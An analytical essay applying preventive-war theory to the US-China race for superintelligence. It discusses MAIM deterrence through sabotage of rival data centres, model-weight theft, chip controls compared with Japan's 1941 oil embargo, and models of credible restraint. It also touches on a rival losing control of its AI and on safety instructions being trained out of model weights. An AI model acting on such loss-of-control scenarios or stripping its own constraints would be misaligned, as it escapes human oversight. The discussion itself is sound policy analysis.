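Suppose, using invented numbers, that a declining state has a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it fights a nuclear war, 80 per cent if it accepts its decline, and 89 per cent if it takes a hard line and avoids war. It should never start the war deliberately, but it should take the hard line whenever it puts the risk of escalation to war below about 11 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore do not rule out confrontation, which is why Copeland studied the Cold War through its crises. If his theory applies to AI, it predicts that a declining leader would turn to sanctions, threats, sabotage and confrontations long before a planned attack.

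Fearon compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent, and the crisis can end in war even if neither side wants one.

AI could make these auctions harder to control. If new tools for tracking submarines or breaking into command systems seemed to give one side even a partial chance of disarming the other, each might fear that its enemy would strike first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI already makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. But Fearon also sees an opposite effect, because commanders who suspect that hackers have entered their own systems may be less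 willing to begin a complicated operation.

Sabotage of AI projects could start such a crisis by itself. If American agents disabled a power station to stop a Chinese company from running a stolen model, they might also cut power to a military headquarters on the same supply. Chinese commanders would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether they were seeing a limited attack on a company or the beginning of a war.

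Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that governments do not start wars by accident. This is compatible with unplanned escalation, because leaders who never wanted a war may still choose each step towards it. He warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one, and advises states not to attempt covert attacks unless they are ready for exposure. Some attacks on AI would be too small or too ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but he doubts that either side could know the threshold in advance.

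## When the follower is the state that fears decline

If the leader in AI built superintelligence first, a state trailing by only a few months could decline much further than the leader would. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at every strategically important task. If only one state had it, that state might invent new weapons, break into its rivals' computer systems and outgrow every other economy. The follower might never recover. China is the follower today, and under Copeland's theory, the weaker of two great powers could start a preventive war if it expects a deep and certain decline.

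Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Copeland as evidence that states have gone to war over such fears. They doubt that the United States or China would do so now, because political leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both states have nuclear weapons. But they think either state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

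### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on the follower's fear. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first by spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by destroying data centres. Since both the United States and China would expect this, neither would try to race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

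Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and describe the sabotage as preemption. By Copeland's and Levy's definitions, it would be a preventive attack, because the leader would not be about to strike anyone. The fear of a rival losing control of its AI also adds a motive that Copeland's theory lacks, since a follower could act on that fear even if it completely trusted the leader's intentions.

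Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | about 60% |
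| The United States will then back down and not risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks and causes the delay, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in a major war. These are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney points out that the second of the three estimates depends partly on the third, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The attacks also range from hacking to nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, and Delaney thinks the severe ones are much less likely. Most of the 42 per cent is therefore the chance of sabotage, which Copeland would class as a hard-line policy short of war.

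Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. AI progresses in many small steps, so there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Spies could rarely learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If each side watched the other for a moment of danger that nobody could define, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

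The lack of a threshold matters for the theory of preventive war as well as for deterrence, because a follower that cannot see a large drop in power coming has no particular moment to act. The leader could exploit this by adding computing power gradually, much as the rising state in Fearon's territorial model never demands enough at once to provoke a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable threshold, the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They expect superintelligence to take months or years to emerge after that point, leaving time to respond. They add that imprecise threats can also deter. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

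The grid is an easier case, because a blackout is visible to everyone. A data centre where machines do all the research may look the same from outside as one where they do half. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as part of deterrence, and its author, David Abecassis, thinks the last stage could take only days or weeks. If so, a follower that waited for this threshold would probably act too late, and one determined to act in time would have to attack on much weaker evidence.

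In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the long period of guessing as the main danger. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also requires openness, which a leader worried about theft has good reason to refuse.

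### How theft changes each side's motive

A follower that can steal the leader's models has much less to fear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a current American model and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney adds that if theft remained possible well into a period of self-improving AI, the United States might never gain a lead large enough to dominate, so China would have no need to attack. Theft therefore weakens the follower's preventive motive but strengthens that of the leader, which sees theft as the loss of its advantage.

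Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the leader already has the advantage it fears losing. This table uses made-up shares of power to show why.

| Situation | Follower's share | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 45 | 55 |
| The leader alone has superintelligence | 10 | 90 |
| The leader has it and the follower copies it | 40 | 60 |

Without theft, the follower expects to fall by 35 points. If it is sure it can copy whatever the leader builds, it expects to fall by only 5. Theft lowers the leader's expected position from 90 to 60, but 60 is still more than it has now, so it is not facing decline in Copeland's sense. Before superintelligence arrives, theft therefore reduces the follower's fear far more than it increases the leader's.

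The balance reverses once only the leader has superintelligence. The leader then has 90 points and would lose 30 from a single theft. The follower might be too weak to attack by then.

The leader can also be more afraid than the follower if no state ever breaks away. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with some fields advancing years before others. A follower that shared this view would see little risk of a collapse, so being able to steal models would not reassure it much. But if a leader relied on its AI lead to make up for a weaker industrial base, even gradual copying could start a deep decline.

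If a chip shortage kept the follower's share at 20 after it had copied the model, the follower would still face a fall of 25 points, while the leader would lose only 10 to the theft. Chip controls therefore weaken the leader's motive to attack in response to theft, but they also make theft much less reassuring to the follower.

The effect of a theft also depends on what each side knows. A theft that the leader doesn't discover reassures the follower without alarming the leader, as Soviet atomic espionage did until 1949. If the leader wrongly suspects a theft, the suspicion alarms the leader without reassuring the follower.

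A reader's comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls the theft of weights a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is a safer way to do this than bombing data centres, but the danger comes when it stops working. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of stealing their rivals' best models or disrupting their development.

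This qualifies Mueller's view that protective measures seldom alarm a rival. Better security is unlikely to alarm a follower that expects to stay close by other means. But if the follower was counting on theft, a leader that secured its laboratories just as its AI began to improve itself would remove that reassurance at the most dangerous moment. Delaney lists forgoing the very highest level of security among the measures that would suit someone who wanted MAIM to work, because rivals could then see what was happening and would have less need for missiles. Few governments would accept that advice, since the same gaps would also let in other thieves.

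### Oil in 1941 and chips today

Copeland's later work gives another reason to worry about a follower that is losing access to foreign goods. Liberal theorists argue that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Many realists argue that dependence on foreign goods tempts a state to seize them. *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) argues that either can be right, depending on whether the dependent state expects trade to continue. If it does, it has a strong reason to keep the peace, but a state that expects its suppliers to cut it off foresees decline and becomes more willing to fight, even while trade is flourishing. *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) applies similar reasoning to American foreign policy and to relations with China.

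A simple calculation shows why expectations matter more than the present volume of trade. Say that trade in a vital good is worth 10 to a state if it continues, and that losing the trade would cost the state 15, because its industry has come to rely on the imports. If p is the chance that trade continues, then

expected value of trade = 10p − 15(1 − p)

The value is 7.5 at a 90 per cent chance, zero at 60 per cent and −7.5 at 30 per cent, though the state may be importing the same amount in all three cases.

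Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. The British and Dutch took similar steps. Japan's reserves would last at most about two years. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet that might have stopped them, although many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

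The case also shows what "inevitable" means in Copeland's theory. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and Japan might have recovered its oil by agreeing. Its decline was certain only if it kept its conquests. But its leaders saw giving them up as another form of decline, so they did not think they had a peaceful way to avoid it.

Chip controls might have a similar effect on China. They have grown since 2022 and tightened again in late 2026, just as American companies were blocking distillation, so two ways of keeping up became harder at once. The controls also come with no equivalent of the demand to leave China, so Beijing cannot end them by making a particular concession. Chinese officials may also see the American lead as more than a commercial matter. Research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, found that Chinese military researchers consistently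 treated the company's abilities as part of American state power (cited in Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*).

But chips differ from oil in ways that make a desperate attack less likely. A navy burns its oil, so Japan could calculate roughly when its ships would stop. Chips keep working for years, so a state without new ones falls behind gradually. China can also make its own chips, though not such good ones, while Japan had almost no oil at home. And China can put pressure on the United States in return, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that American industry needs.

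China would also gain less by conquest than Japan could hope to. The obvious target is Taiwan, which Rendall and colleagues note makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Japan could hope to repair captured oil wells, but Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers that would stop arriving once war began. However, if the factories were destroyed, a China already cut off from the best chips would lose less than the United States. Chip controls thus remove one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone, even if China has little hope of capturing anything useful there.

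American policy has not been consistent either. Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not always behaved as if it were in a race. China has therefore had reason to lower p in the formula in some months and raise it in others.

The strongest evidence against the comparison with Japan is that Chinese leaders do not seem to regard advanced AI as vital in the way that oil was to Japan. According to Mazarr, most reports say that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and expect no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is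 trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story of such a race.

This evidence is mostly second-hand, and a government that feared American superintelligence might have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Views can also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. If Chinese leaders are as relaxed as they appear, they have little motive to attack now, whatever the United States does with its chips. But if AI then advances faster than they expect, they could soon conclude that a good they had thought merely useful is vital, and that they have already lost access to it.

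### Whether the leader can promise restraint

The United States might lower the risk by convincing China that it would not use superintelligence to destroy China as an independent state. Patell and Guest examine how it could make such a promise credible. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks heavy today might mean nothing to a country that AI had made many times richer and stronger. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once domination became possible.

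Their mathematical model shows how large the penalty would have to be. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader makes a promise that would cost it m to break, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Domination is worth V to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. An aggressive leader therefore keeps its promise only if

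m ≥ V

If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and breaking the promise would lose it 30 in reputation, it will break the promise. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't help, because an aggressive leader would spend the same amount to be left alone until it was ready. If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, both kinds of leader will hold back, so the rival doesn't have to find out which kind it faces.

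Patell and Guest also consider an aggressive leader that fears losing its lead. If it holds back, its rival may catch up, a loss to the leader of r. The leader then keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least V + r, which is 120 when r is 20. Theft would increase r, because a leader whose models leak has to use its advantage quickly or lose it. The follower's ability to steal makes lasting American domination less likely, but it also makes an American promise of restraint harder to believe.

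Some of the measures they suggest are modest, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes or appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. They expect that none of these would be enough on its own. A more binding arrangement would place a large number of American AI chips in a country outside US control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This penalty would not depend on reputation. But a state strong enough to overpower China might also be able to overpower the host, and it would be hard to find a number of chips large enough to restrain Washington but small enough that Washington would agree to send them abroad.

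Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States after it gained a decisive advantage, when other countries could no longer apply the usual pressure. The United States could build the promise into its AI systems by instructing them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same instructions. But developers cannot yet make AI systems follow such instructions reliably, and anyone with a system's weights can cheaply train some of the instructions away. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without them.

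Checking that would require very intrusive inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware. This could help China see what American forces were deploying, but a civilian system able to design new weapons would remain a threat.

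Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their own AI industries able to survive an attack. Such a promise is easier to keep than a promise of restraint after superintelligence, because each side could still retaliate if the other broke it. It would do less to reassure a follower that feared what the leader's project would eventually produce.

The United States may not need to reassure China completely. China would feel threatened only if it thought that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If China gave each of these an even chance, the overall danger would be 12.5 per cent. Halving the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way would reduce the danger to about 6 per cent, which could be enough to make China wait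 rather than risk nuclear war.

Patell and Guest point out that the promise might also need to hold only until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rival has caught up. If China expected to copy an American breakthrough within a year, chips held abroad would have to restrain the United States for only about a year. If security and chip controls delayed the copying to ten years, the chips would have to restrain the United States through at least two presidential elections and a decade of AI-driven growth.
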